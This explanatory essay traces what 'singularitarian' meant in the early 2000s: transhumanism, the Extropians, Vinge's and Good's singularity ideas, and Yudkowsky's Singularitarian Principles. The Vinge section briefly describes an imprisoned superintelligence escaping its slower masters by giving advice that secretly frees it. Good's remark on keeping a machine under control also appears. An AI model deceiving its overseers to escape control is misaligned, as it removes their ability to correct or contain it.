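# What "singularitarian" meant in the early 2000s, and how it differed from "transhumanist"

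## Transhumanists, Extropians and the idea of a singularity before 1999

In the early 2000s a singularitarian was someone who expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence and, in the stricter use of the word, worked to make that happen. The word dates from 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on artificial intelligence, gave it the stricter meaning around 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil loosened it again in a 2005 book. It arose among transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The two words are easy to confuse because of this shared origin. The early singularitarians were concerned with a particular event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever follows from it, which they called the Singularity and which not all transhumanists expected.

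### Transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself and still remain human (Bostrom, 2005). The modern sense comes from Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More treats Huxley's use as a separate coinage that came to light only years after the movement had arrived at the word independently.

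More published his definition of transhumanism in 1990. More (1998) repeated it in a message to the Extropians' mailing list, headed *Re: Definitions for Transhumanism*, for readers who were drafting new ones. He defined transhumanism as any philosophy of life that seeks to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". The definition covers a class of philosophies, including More's own. It contains no date or decisive event, and it does not single out artificial intelligence.

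Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, had started that exchange. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) asked how other people answered when somebody wanted to know what transhumanism was. He used to reply that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations. He now preferred to say that technology will dramatically transform the human condition, and that using rational methods to overcome those limitations is a good thing. The new answer added a forecast. That October, More offered two definitions, one that included values and one that was "non-normative". Under the second, transhumanism was simply the view that people could extend their lives, raise their intelligence and redesign themselves "in the next couple of centuries". People who talked about a singularity generally expected change sooner than that.

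The definitions shared the premise that human nature is not fixed. Ordinary politics and futurology allow for changes in wealth, tools and culture but assume that the human condition stays fundamentally the same. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) presented transhumanism as a rejection of that assumption.

The closest thing to a common creed was a declaration drafted in 1998 by twenty-two people, including More, Bostrom and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) lists their names, but its current text is a later revision. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), by the sociologist James Hughes, reprints all seven points in their early wording. The drafters predicted that technology would radically change humanity, and said that people might redesign ageing, the limits of human and artificial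 intellects, suffering, and confinement to the Earth. They claimed that anyone who wished to extend their mental and physical capacities had a moral right to do so. They thought it would be tragic if technophobia prevented these benefits, or if a disaster involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. They cared about the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and supported no political party.

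None of the seven points mentions a singularity. A person could sign the document while expecting no change more sudden than a century of gradual improvement in medicine, and many transhumanists expected roughly that. As late as 2005, Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others thought it more likely that progress in AI would never bring any very sudden and dramatic change.

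### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

More, who had changed his name from Max O'Connor as a sign of his commitment to constant improvement, founded the journal *Extropy* in 1988 with a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They used "extropy" to mean intelligence, vitality and growth, as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. A mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Small groups met in California, Washington and Boston, but the movement existed mainly on the mailing list. According to Hughes, most people who called themselves Extropians had never met another one.

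More summed up the philosophy in five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, the political principle, meant that free people trading and cooperating without central direction produce a better society than a state can design. Hughes traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. In 1991 the journal ran an essay by Morrow on privately produced law. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by list members Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, included Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's anarcho-capitalist *The Machinery of Freedom* among ten books that covered the basics. It also stated "the libertarian orientation of most extropians" as fact.

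In 2000 Max More replaced spontaneous order with "open society", a principle that allowed for the rule of law and several kinds of liberal state, and he argued that his philosophy was not libertarian as such. His readers' politics changed less. In a poll of list participants in February and March 2002, 56 per cent of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics. More than 80 per cent were men and more than half were under thirty. The poll covered only list participants who chose to answer, so it may not represent everyone who had ever subscribed to the journal.

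Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. (This date is Bostrom's own; Hughes gives 1997.) They wanted an organisation that was for transhumanists "across the political spectrum" and that academics could take seriously. Bostrom adds that they hoped to avoid the "cultishness" some critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

The political difference between the WTA and the Extropians shows best in the WTA's answer to a stock objection, that enhancement would go to the rich. In its 1999 FAQ, Bostrom and his collaborators first replied, as any Extropian could have, that new technologies start expensive and become cheap, and that a ban would be misguided. They then suggested remedies that nobody strictly committed to spontaneous order would have offered. A society that found the resulting inequality unacceptable, they wrote,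 could tax and redistribute more, and could even provide genetic enhancement through social security.

Hughes draws a sharper contrast, portraying the Extropians as an elitist group that dismissed the dangers of technology and the WTA as the democratic alternative. He took a side in the dispute, since he wanted a left-wing transhumanism and became the WTA's secretary, so his description should be discounted somewhat. The documents and the poll do support what he says about the Extropians' libertarianism. The two camps also overlapped considerably. More and Morrow helped draft the Declaration, and by 2002, after what Hughes calls a tense start, the Extropy Institute had affiliated with the WTA.

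### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person on record as applying "singularity" to human history, though the record is second-hand. In a tribute published in 1958, after von Neumann's death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For instance, 1/(T − x) grows without limit as x approaches T. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, concerns the pace of change and does not mention thinking machines.

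In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. The main step in his reasoning is hard to dispute, but his argument leaves open how much better each generation of machines would be than the last, and how long each would take to arrive.

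Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. He recalled in 2001 that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which is beyond understanding. He also complained that novelists who set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

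Ten years later he set the idea out at length, in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
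- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he was confident mainly because hardware was improving steadily. He thought improving people with computers, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments as one way to practise.

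Vinge argued for sudden change by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them. People can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a mind locked up. He asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would find some helpful advice to give that also happened to free them. He considered human extinction a possible outcome. He also thought that competition made the singularity unavoidable if it was possible, yet he insisted that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, just as a small push can decide how an avalanche starts.

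He acknowledged that he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Progress would then level off without any machine becoming conscious.

Writers often mistakenly date the whole idea to this paper. Hughes wrote in 2002 that Vinge "first proposed" the Singularity in a 1993 essay, and the economist Robin Hanson made a milder mistake in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, calling it Vinge's first article on the topic. The *Omni* piece is ten years older, and Vinge quoted both Ulam's recollection and Good's argument in the 1993 paper itself. In 1993 he added the list of routes, the dates and the reasoning about what would follow.

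### Three ideas under one word

Vinge knew that he had changed von Neumann's meaning. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Others kept the older meaning or made up new ones. In the Extropians' FAQ, Hibbert and colleagues gave two definitions. In the first, technology raises population, more people means more brains working on inventions, and progress speeds up until it nears physical limits such as the speed of light. The Singularity is the time when progress is fastest, after which it slows. The second, which they credited to Vinge's fiction, is the horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. They noted that, awkwardly, such a horizon should recede as one moves towards it.

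They also showed how people arrived at dates. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and a synapse fires at most 1,000 times a second, for a total of about 10¹⁷ bits a second. A desktop computer in 1998 managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a firm could buy a hundred of them and reach roughly 2 × 10¹², which was still 50,000 times slower than the brain. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, closing that gap takes sixteen doublings, or about 32 years, which gives a date around 2030. The most common guess among Extropians was 2035. The calculation covers only hardware, so it is no reason to think the software would be ready by then. Vinge himself had expected that difficulty to cause "lots of false starts".

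In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to debate a single concept of the singularity, Vinge's. He invited thirty-four people to comment on it, received thirteen replies, and opened the discussion to the Extropians' list for two weeks that September. The result disappointed him. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his concept to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He no longer included speed, since he now allowed for a "soft takeoff" as well as a hard one. For Hanson, speed was the whole issue. He granted that superhuman AI might well appear eventually and that people now would struggle to picture its world. He called radical the idea that this would happen within decades and then transform everything within a few years.

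By December 1999 the confusion had reached the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, where columnist Michael Swaine took the Singularity to mean the rapid pace of change and the failure of prediction that comes with it. Yudkowsky objected in a letter published in March 2000, which he reposted the following year under the heading *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He conceded that people often used the word in Swaine's way but denied that this was its historical meaning. According to Yudkowsky, Vinge had borrowed the word from black holes to describe a breakdown of understanding, others then began to project dates from graphs, and soon any curve that went to infinity could be called a singularity. One such curve was the hyperbola that fits world population, which becomes infinite in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that the true meaning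 was "the rise of greater-than-human intelligence" and the resulting failure of our predictions.

The letter gives a lopsided history of the word, starting with Vinge and leaving out von Neumann, whose remark about accelerating progress is closer to Swaine's usage than to Yudkowsky's. But it is good evidence that in early 2000, just as singularitarians were taking up the word for their own purposes, they already had to argue over what it meant.

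Yudkowsky later stopped looking for one true meaning of "singularity" and classified the competing meanings instead. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| Idea | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions, AI included, with fair precision. | Kurzweil |
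| Event horizon | Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can use that intelligence to make smarter minds still. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs quickly up to superintelligence. | Good, Yudkowsky |

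The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computing power through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. Anyone who holds the strong event-horizon view must object that the forecaster can't predict what a superhuman mind will do. Anyone who holds the strong intelligence-explosion view must object that progress would depart from the old trend as soon as machines were doing the research. The texts themselves don't divide so neatly. Vinge's 1993 paper combines a hardware trend, runaway growth in intelligence and a limit on predicting the future, and Yudkowsky's own letter of 2000 had included both the rise of superhuman intelligence and the failure of prediction in a single definition.

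Even so, some people accepted one of these ideas and rejected another. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians' list, thought it plausible that computers would one day multiply humanity's problem-solving power by millions or billions, but he did not think this made the future wholly unpredictable. People often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects, and Finney (1998) took the comparison literally. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, yet it avoids large animals and so escapes some of the people who would catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive by living off humans. Their crude model of human beings works for the few things they need to predict, and our model of posthumans might too. Activism depended on some foresight of this kind, because if nobody could predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of creating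 them to another.

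## From believer to activist: how the word was defined

### Mark Plus's coinage

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Extropians liked to invent words and to give themselves new names. A 1995 cover story on the movement in The Observer, a British newspaper, described both habits and gave "Plus" as an example of an upbeat adopted name. Plus coined several other words in 1991. More's list of Extropian neologisms credits him with "evoluture", a half-serious word for an organism that evolved, as opposed to a creature. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a larger and later glossary, adds his words for recovering from belief in a God, for putting off arrangements to have oneself frozen after death, and for a brain implant that makes up for neurological deficiencies "such as normal human intelligence". Nothing suggests that Plus meant "singularitarian" as the name of a movement.

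His exact definition is uncertain. The two versions in circulation both come from Yudkowsky, writing about ten years later. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted a "previous definition" that he said was not his own. It defines a singularitarian as someone who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will bring human history to a singularity. The other version is "one who believes the concept of a Singularity".

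The shorter wording comes from an exchange on the Extropians' list in December 2001. The Extropy Institute had kept its dictionary of coinages, *Neologisms of Extropy*, since the early 1990s, but nobody had properly updated it since 1994. On 23 December More posted a new draft and gave "singularitarian" as an example of the obvious missing terms he had not yet tried to add. Less than an hour and a half later Yudkowsky sent in a batch of entries, including one for that word. He wrote that Plus had originally defined it by belief, that it had since come to mean "Singularity activist" or "friend of the Singularity", and that the new meaning was his own, from 2000. The *Lexicon of Terms*, which directs readers to the Institute's dictionary, carries this entry almost word for word. Yudkowsky, who had changed the word's meaning, therefore wrote the summary that looks like the Extropians' original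 record of it.

The longer version is probably closer to what Plus wrote. Yudkowsky put it in quotation marks as a complete definition, whereas the shorter one isn't quite grammatical and reads like a paraphrase. The longer version also suits his purpose less well, because it already contains the verb "advocates" and he was about to announce that he was turning a word for believers into a word for advocates. If he had been reconstructing the definition from memory, he would more likely have written "believes", as he did in 2001.

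In either wording, Plus defines a singularitarian by a belief about what will happen. Someone could therefore be a singularitarian in this sense while dreading the singularity or having no feelings about it.

### How Yudkowsky took it over

Yudkowsky later said that Plus had coined the word but "didn't do much with it". When Yudkowsky decided to build a singularitarian movement, he said, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", and Plus agreed. The remark appears as an undated quotation on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It is one party's recollection, but it is plausible, and Yudkowsky continued to credit Plus with coining the word. The agreement was a courtesy between two people who shared a mailing list, and it did not oblige anyone else to use the word in the new way.

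Yudkowsky's own usage had changed before he wrote the Principles. In November 1996, in a discussion of a form letter for newcomers, he advised against mentioning the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity". He was advocating an idea, much as in Plus's definition of the word. By December 1998 he was calling himself "a fanatic Singularitarian", which he explained as wanting something smarter, more powerful and more ethical than himself to exist. He did not mind how it came about, and wrote that wishing for a Singularity from a genie in a bottle would satisfy him as well as building one by hand.

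By then a singularitarian was someone who wanted the Singularity to happen, but the word did not yet require acting on that wish. It took on that meaning in April 1999, when Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a restricted mailing list for singularitarians and described them as people interested in bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible. The Principles therefore set out and defended a meaning he had already been using for some months.

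### The Singularitarian Principles

The document is dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised it on 19 April 2001, and the surviving text mixes passages written at different times. He describes the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, created in 2000, as a future organization in one passage and an existing one in another. Several passages discuss Friendly AI, his name for an AI designed to stay benevolent as it becomes more intelligent than people. He dated that term only to 2000 as well. Any given sentence is therefore good evidence of what he thought by April 2001, but it may not have been in the first version.

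Yudkowsky began by imagining the world a few years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to run a "Transcendence". Everyone who takes the matter seriously is trying to influence it. He asked who would count as a singularitarian in that "madhouse". The word would be useless there if it meant a believer in the Singularity, since nearly everybody would be one.

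In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an absolute test that applied even to a singularitarian AI. That required so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition and five more as descriptions of what singularitarians tended to think. A person could reject any of those five and still be a singularitarian.

Yudkowsky said openly that the document was meant to make the community more cohesive, give outsiders a summary, and let people say "Singularitarians believe" with some confidence about what followed. He also hoped to shape singularitarians themselves "by shaping the meme", meaning the idea as it spread from person to person. He was recruiting, so he wanted a definition that would attract some people and keep others out, rather than one that recorded how people used the word.

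Under this definition, a singularitarian believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and works to that end. In Yudkowsky's reading, both parts of the word had changed meaning. The ending "-arian" had changed from "believer in" to an active advocate, and "Singularity" from the idea of a singularity to the event itself.

He needed both changes. If he had changed only the ending, a singularitarian would have been someone who campaigned for the idea, trying to persuade people that a singularity was coming. If he had changed only the object, the word would have covered anyone who looked forward to the event, including people who planned to wait for it. With both changes, it means someone who, in his phrase, "acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Persuading others still counts, but only as a way of making the event more likely.

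In other respects the definition is broad. A singularitarian may want only a particular kind of Singularity, or value it as a means to something else. They may simply think it better than the alternatives, without enthusiasm, or help out of curiosity. Yudkowsky even included people who used "Singularity" to mean a drastic global change caused by accelerating progress, with no mention of superhuman minds. For membership, he cared more about what people did than about which concept of the Singularity they held, though in a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* at about the same time he insisted that the word had one true meaning.

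### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity concerns what a person expects. Singularitarians disagreed about whether the result would be comprehensible, how large the gap between humans and their successors would be, and whether the chain of improvements would stop at superintelligence or go further. Yudkowsky thought these disagreements should have little effect on how people divided their efforts. He thought this held even if one person expected only enormously faster economic growth and an end to poverty and hunger, while another expected the mass of the planet to become tiny computers, with every human being living inside them in a private paradise.

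He included the principle anyway because he thought that people who try to picture the most intelligent being they can start to remodel themselves on it. They learn to recognise parts of their own personality as accidents of human evolution, and try to remove or counteract them. So, in his view, the strength of a person's vision determines what sort of singularitarian they become.

This is a strange part of a definition because it excludes hardly anyone. It describes an effect of holding the belief and gives no way to tell who holds it. The practical claim is also weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky's examples are nearly all good outcomes of different sizes, and people who agree that an outcome is good may well agree on how to reach it. They would disagree much more if one of them thought that a carelessly built AI would kill everyone, since that person would put safety ahead of speed.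 Yudkowsky conceded elsewhere in the revised text that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

Activism is the principle that does most to separate the new sense from the old. Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a major goal in the cognitive sense, one that can generate new plans and subgoals of its own. It isn't enough to help when a chance happens to come up. A singularitarian looks for chances and creates them where there are none. He treated the principle as a matter of degree and put figures on it:

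| Level of activity | How far the principle holds |
|---|---|
| Helping when an opportunity comes up | 25% |
| Seeking out opportunities | 50% |
| Full-scale planning and creating opportunities | 80% |

A programmer who answers a friend's question about AI would be at the bottom of this scale, one who looks for a project to join would be in the middle, and one who starts a project would be near the top. The figures illustrate that there is no sharp line between a sympathiser and an activist. They are not precise measurements, and Yudkowsky gave no method for arriving at them.

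He then softened the requirement considerably. Because what people achieve depends on their talents and on what needs doing, he said that the scale measured the will and dedication that would usually lead to such activity. He admitted that many singularitarians were less active than they would like, and said that for the time being their activism might consist "simply of waiting for something to do". This was realistic for a group with no research programme to join, but it makes the definition hard for outsiders to apply, because a singularitarian who is waiting for something to do behaves exactly like a believer who intends to do nothing.

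Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity has to be a natural event that people trigger with technology. Yudkowsky borrowed a rule of thumb from arguments over the line between science fiction and fantasy, which says that anything done by pressing a button is technology and anything done by chanting a spell is magic. Greater-than-human intelligence must therefore involve better hardware, whether in a computer or in a brain. A new philosophy of life would not qualify, however much wiser it made its followers. He also ruled out treating the Singularity as humanity's destiny for moral reasons, and held that it would happen only if people made it happen.

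He justified the rule by saying that he expected "a lot of loonies" to adopt the word if singularitarians went public, and that so powerful a concept was easy to distort or hijack. He wanted people to regard anyone who broke the rule as a "poser". He thought the word would stop meaning anything if it covered every prophecy about a higher intelligence. He did not object to magic in principle, and wrote that if somebody convinced him a ritual would create an AI, he would perform it at once.

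Globalism requires singularitarians to share whatever fate they expect for the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky was replying to people who imagined that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe, while everyone else scraped along or died. He thought this prediction was wrong because forces of that size would affect all human beings alike, as a tidal wave would sweep across a whole pond regardless of differences within it. But his definition did not require singularitarians to agree with him about this. They could believe that the first group would win everything, provided that they were willing to let a fellow singularitarian be first.

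The principle does not require altruism. Yudkowsky wrote that you can work for the Singularity in order to become a god, but only if you believe that everyone else can become one too. You can expect it to wipe out humanity and replace us with something better, but only if you expect to die along with everyone else. In 1998 he had declared that he did not care what happened to the human race or to himself afterwards, and that position would have satisfied the principle because he made no exception for himself.

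Again, he was partly trying to keep people he did not want from claiming the word. He feared that without this principle, outsiders might call singularitarians Nazis and be correct. Transhumanists had worried about this before. The *Lexicon of Terms* records a joke word that Dale Carrico coined in 1996 for the mistaken idea that powerful technologies would wipe out everyone except transhumanists during the singularity, and that some transhumanists would be pleased.

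### Hard cases

Yudkowsky discussed several borderline cases. The table adds a few others whose classification follows from what he wrote. "Uploading" means transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

| Person | Singularitarian? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a singularity and does nothing about it | No | She believes but has no will to act. |
| Wants to help but has found nothing useful to do | Yes | Activism is a matter of will as well as results. |
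| Helps only out of curiosity | Yes | The motive makes no difference. |
| Expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, herself included, and thinks it worth creating anyway | Yes | She shares the fate that she expects for others. |
| Wants to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind | No | She wants a private Singularity, which makes her a "posthumanist". |
| Tries to summon a higher intelligence by ritual | No | The method is not technological. |
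| Builds AI in the hope of triggering Armageddon | Disputable | Yudkowsky's remarks point both ways. |
| Would count a rival's success as her own failure | No | She cares about who creates the Singularity more than whether it happens. |

The old and new meanings differ most clearly over a person who expects a singularity but does nothing to bring it about. Plus's definition, at least in its shorter wording, includes her, but the new one excludes her, and other singularitarians accepted this. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, from the early 2000s, defined a singularitarian as a person who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", and added that someone could expect it to occur without being one.

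However, Worley also wrote that singularitarians regarded the Singularity as inevitable, so they emphasized making it safe. This fits badly with Yudkowsky's phrase about increasing the chance of a Singularity, because if it is certain to happen, people can influence only when it comes and how well it goes. Someone who worked only on safety, and even accepted some delay for its sake, would fail a test based on increasing the chance of a Singularity. She would pass if the test allowed work toward one particular kind of Singularity, as Yudkowsky's definition did in his opening remarks. This second reading became the more important one as singularitarians turned to Friendly AI.

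Yudkowsky's example of a woman who wants to be the first upload is more awkward for his definition. He defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he admitted that an uploaded mind that improved itself would qualify. The woman thinks this desirable and works hard to bring it about, so she meets his short definition of a singularitarian, though the principle of Globalism alone excludes her.

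Her unwillingness to lose disqualifies her. A singularitarian may share her forecast that the first upload will win everything, as long as they would gladly let another singularitarian go first. Yudkowsky's label for her, "posthumanist", was also his own choice, and here it means someone who wants to become posthuman and does not care what happens to the people left behind.

Yudkowsky wrote that someone who wants to bring about Armageddon, "rather than the Singularity as such", should call himself an Armageddonist. But he had already allowed people to value the Singularity as a means to some greater end, and he went on to say that he had no problem with religious motives. He asked religious singularitarians to mention their beliefs at most once and to keep them out of the engineering. Someone who believed that superhuman AI would trigger Armageddon could therefore still be a singularitarian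 if he followed those rules.

Globalism gives a stronger reason to exclude most such people, though Yudkowsky did not apply it to this case. In the usual Christian versions of the end of the world, the faithful are saved and the rest are not. A man who hopes to trigger it and expects to be among the saved is not willing to share the fate of the majority, so he fails Globalism just as the first upload does. A believer who thought that everyone would be saved, or that everyone would perish, would not fail it.

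Yudkowsky wrote that the community had no place for anyone who would accept only her own development of AI as success. Singularitarians were united, he said, because "your success counts as my success". He conceded that Globalism could not guarantee this by itself. It also needed the principle against suppressing other people's technologies, which was one of the five descriptive principles and was not binding. Resentment of rivals' success became a more serious problem later.

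The ruling makes sense if her motive is vanity. But if she objects to the rival because she thinks his AI will be dangerous, his success really would be a failure to her, and she could point out that Yudkowsky allowed people to support one kind of Singularity and not others. The Principles have no rule for telling the two motives apart. That hardly mattered to someone who expected superintelligence to be good whoever built it. But anyone who thought its goodness depended on careful design would have honest reasons to prefer some builders to others.

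### The analogy with "libertarian"

Yudkowsky defended Globalism by comparing "singularitarian" with "libertarian", a word most Extropians already applied to themselves. A libertarian, he argued, advocates liberty for a whole society. Someone who wants liberty only for himself could support a monarchy or a dictatorship, as long as he is in charge. The libertarian's reasons do not matter. Objectivists, the followers of Ayn Rand, regard altruism as evil and are still libertarians. Others take the position on pragmatic grounds, or because an astrologer told them to. In the same way, he said, a singularitarian advocates a Singularity for the human race, and may do so for purely selfish reasons.

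The comparison separates what people advocate from why they advocate it. This was useful in a community where several ethical theories were founded on selfishness and a demand for altruism would have started an argument. The comparison also shows that a thoroughly selfish person can satisfy Globalism, so it is not a moral test.

The analogy with liberty works less well as an argument for the principle. A country can have liberty for one person without having it for everybody, but the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is a single event. If the first upload achieves it, the event has occurred, whatever happens to everyone else. To make the analogy work, Yudkowsky had to say that "Singularity" inside the word "singularitarian" meant the event as seen from the perspective of the vast majority of humanity, a restriction "Singularity" doesn't have elsewhere in the text. He had earlier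 presented the word as simply "Singularity" plus "arian", but that derivation works only if "Singularity" changes its meaning.

The analogy with "libertarian" also makes globalism sound more benevolent than it is. A libertarian wants other people to have something good. Globalism requires only that a singularitarian accept for herself whatever she expects for others, including extinction. The political equivalent would be a man who supported universal slavery and was willing to be a slave, and nobody would call him a libertarian.

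Activism raises a further difficulty, because someone who thinks the state should be much smaller is a libertarian even if he never joins a party or writes a letter. If "singularitarian" worked the same way, it would cover people who merely thought the Singularity desirable, and the central change that Yudkowsky wanted would fail. The ending "-arian" can mark a practice, as in "vegetarian", or a doctrine, as in "Unitarian", so Yudkowsky was free to choose the active sense, but the form of the word didn't require it.

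His practical argument for Globalism is stronger. A small movement that hoped to create superhuman intelligence would rightly look sinister if it welcomed people who planned to leave everyone else behind.

### Defining a word without authority

Despite this strictness, Yudkowsky repeatedly denied that he was in charge. He wrote in the preface that being a singularitarian was a personal decision and that he had no particular authority to define the Principles. Yet in the same document he announced that he was "redefining" the word, said that he would be strict about naturalism, and told readers whom to regard as a poser. He had made similar denials in the charter of the 1999 mailing list, and did so again in September 2000, when somebody on the Extropians' list joked that believers in the singularity should be called "Eliezerarians".

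The two positions can mostly be reconciled. He disclaimed authority over people and over the descriptive principles, which he presented as majority opinion. He often worded the definition as a proposal, writing of naturalism, "I think we should all treat it as a necessary part". Anyone may propose a definition, and it succeeds if other people adopt it. But his later account of asking Plus for ownership suggests he thought he had a special claim to the word. His proposals also carried more weight than a stranger's because he was founding the movement the word named.

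Worley adopted the activist definition and called it about as official as a definition gets, but he did not accept all of Yudkowsky's Principles as binding. He described them as "just his ideas" about how singularitarians should be. In his dictionary entry of December 2001, Yudkowsky too left out Globalism and Ultratechnology, and kept only the point that a singularitarian acts to bring about a Singularity.

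Outside that circle, the older meaning survived. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013), a wiki page on a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started, recorded that some people used the word for anyone who predicted a technological singularity. Lincoln Cannon, an American transhumanist, wrote in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016) that people took him for a singularitarian when he spoke enthusiastically about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They assumed he was someone who "advocates the idea of the Technological Singularity", which is very nearly the definition Yudkowsky had set out to replace sixteen years earlier.

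## What singularitarians meant to do, and how that changed

Singularitarians were defined as people who worked toward greater-than-human intelligence, but the definition didn't specify why they should want it or how fast they should go. Yudkowsky addressed both questions in the optional part of his Principles. In 2000 he wanted to go as fast as possible. The institute he founded that summer now campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence.

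### The five descriptive principles

Yudkowsky based the five descriptive principles on opinions about how the universe works, so someone could refute one without weakening the case for a Singularity.

He called the best outcome Apotheosis, in which every human being goes on growing in mind and personality and never has to die. He admitted that it might be out of reach, because superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. The principle was also altruistic. About 150,000 people die every day, and he believed that by working for the Singularity he was working to permanently end death, poverty, cruelty and old age.

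Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, responded to the common worry that people would get bored in such a future. He argued that a smarter mind tires sooner of any one puzzle but can take on far more new ones. A person who has solved the Rubik's Cube may still enjoy a four-dimensional version, while a more intelligent being would see the two as the same problem and move on to harder ones. He conceded that he lacked the mathematics to show that the supply of puzzles grows fast enough.

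Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky claimed that creating the Singularity as fast as possible was humanity's best chance of survival. He thought people might share this goal even if everyone knew that superintelligence would exterminate humanity, because dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. This argument requires that something better be created, so it does not cover an AI that killed everyone and then did nothing worthwhile.

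The principle of Intelligence was to defer to smarter minds. A Neanderthal could not have followed the arguments that philosophers use now, and Yudkowsky thought his own views of five years earlier had been wrong. He inferred that at least as many fundamental arguments remained undiscovered as had been found, and that a greater intelligence was the best hope of finding them. He also meant the principle to guard against fanaticism, by forbidding singularitarians to excuse bad thinking because it served the cause. His inference about greater intelligence has a gap, though, because intelligence may help a mind discover what is good for people without giving it a reason to care.

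Independence meant that each singularitarian pursued the Singularity as a personal goal and would carry on even if all the others died. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to get what they already wanted. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the community's.

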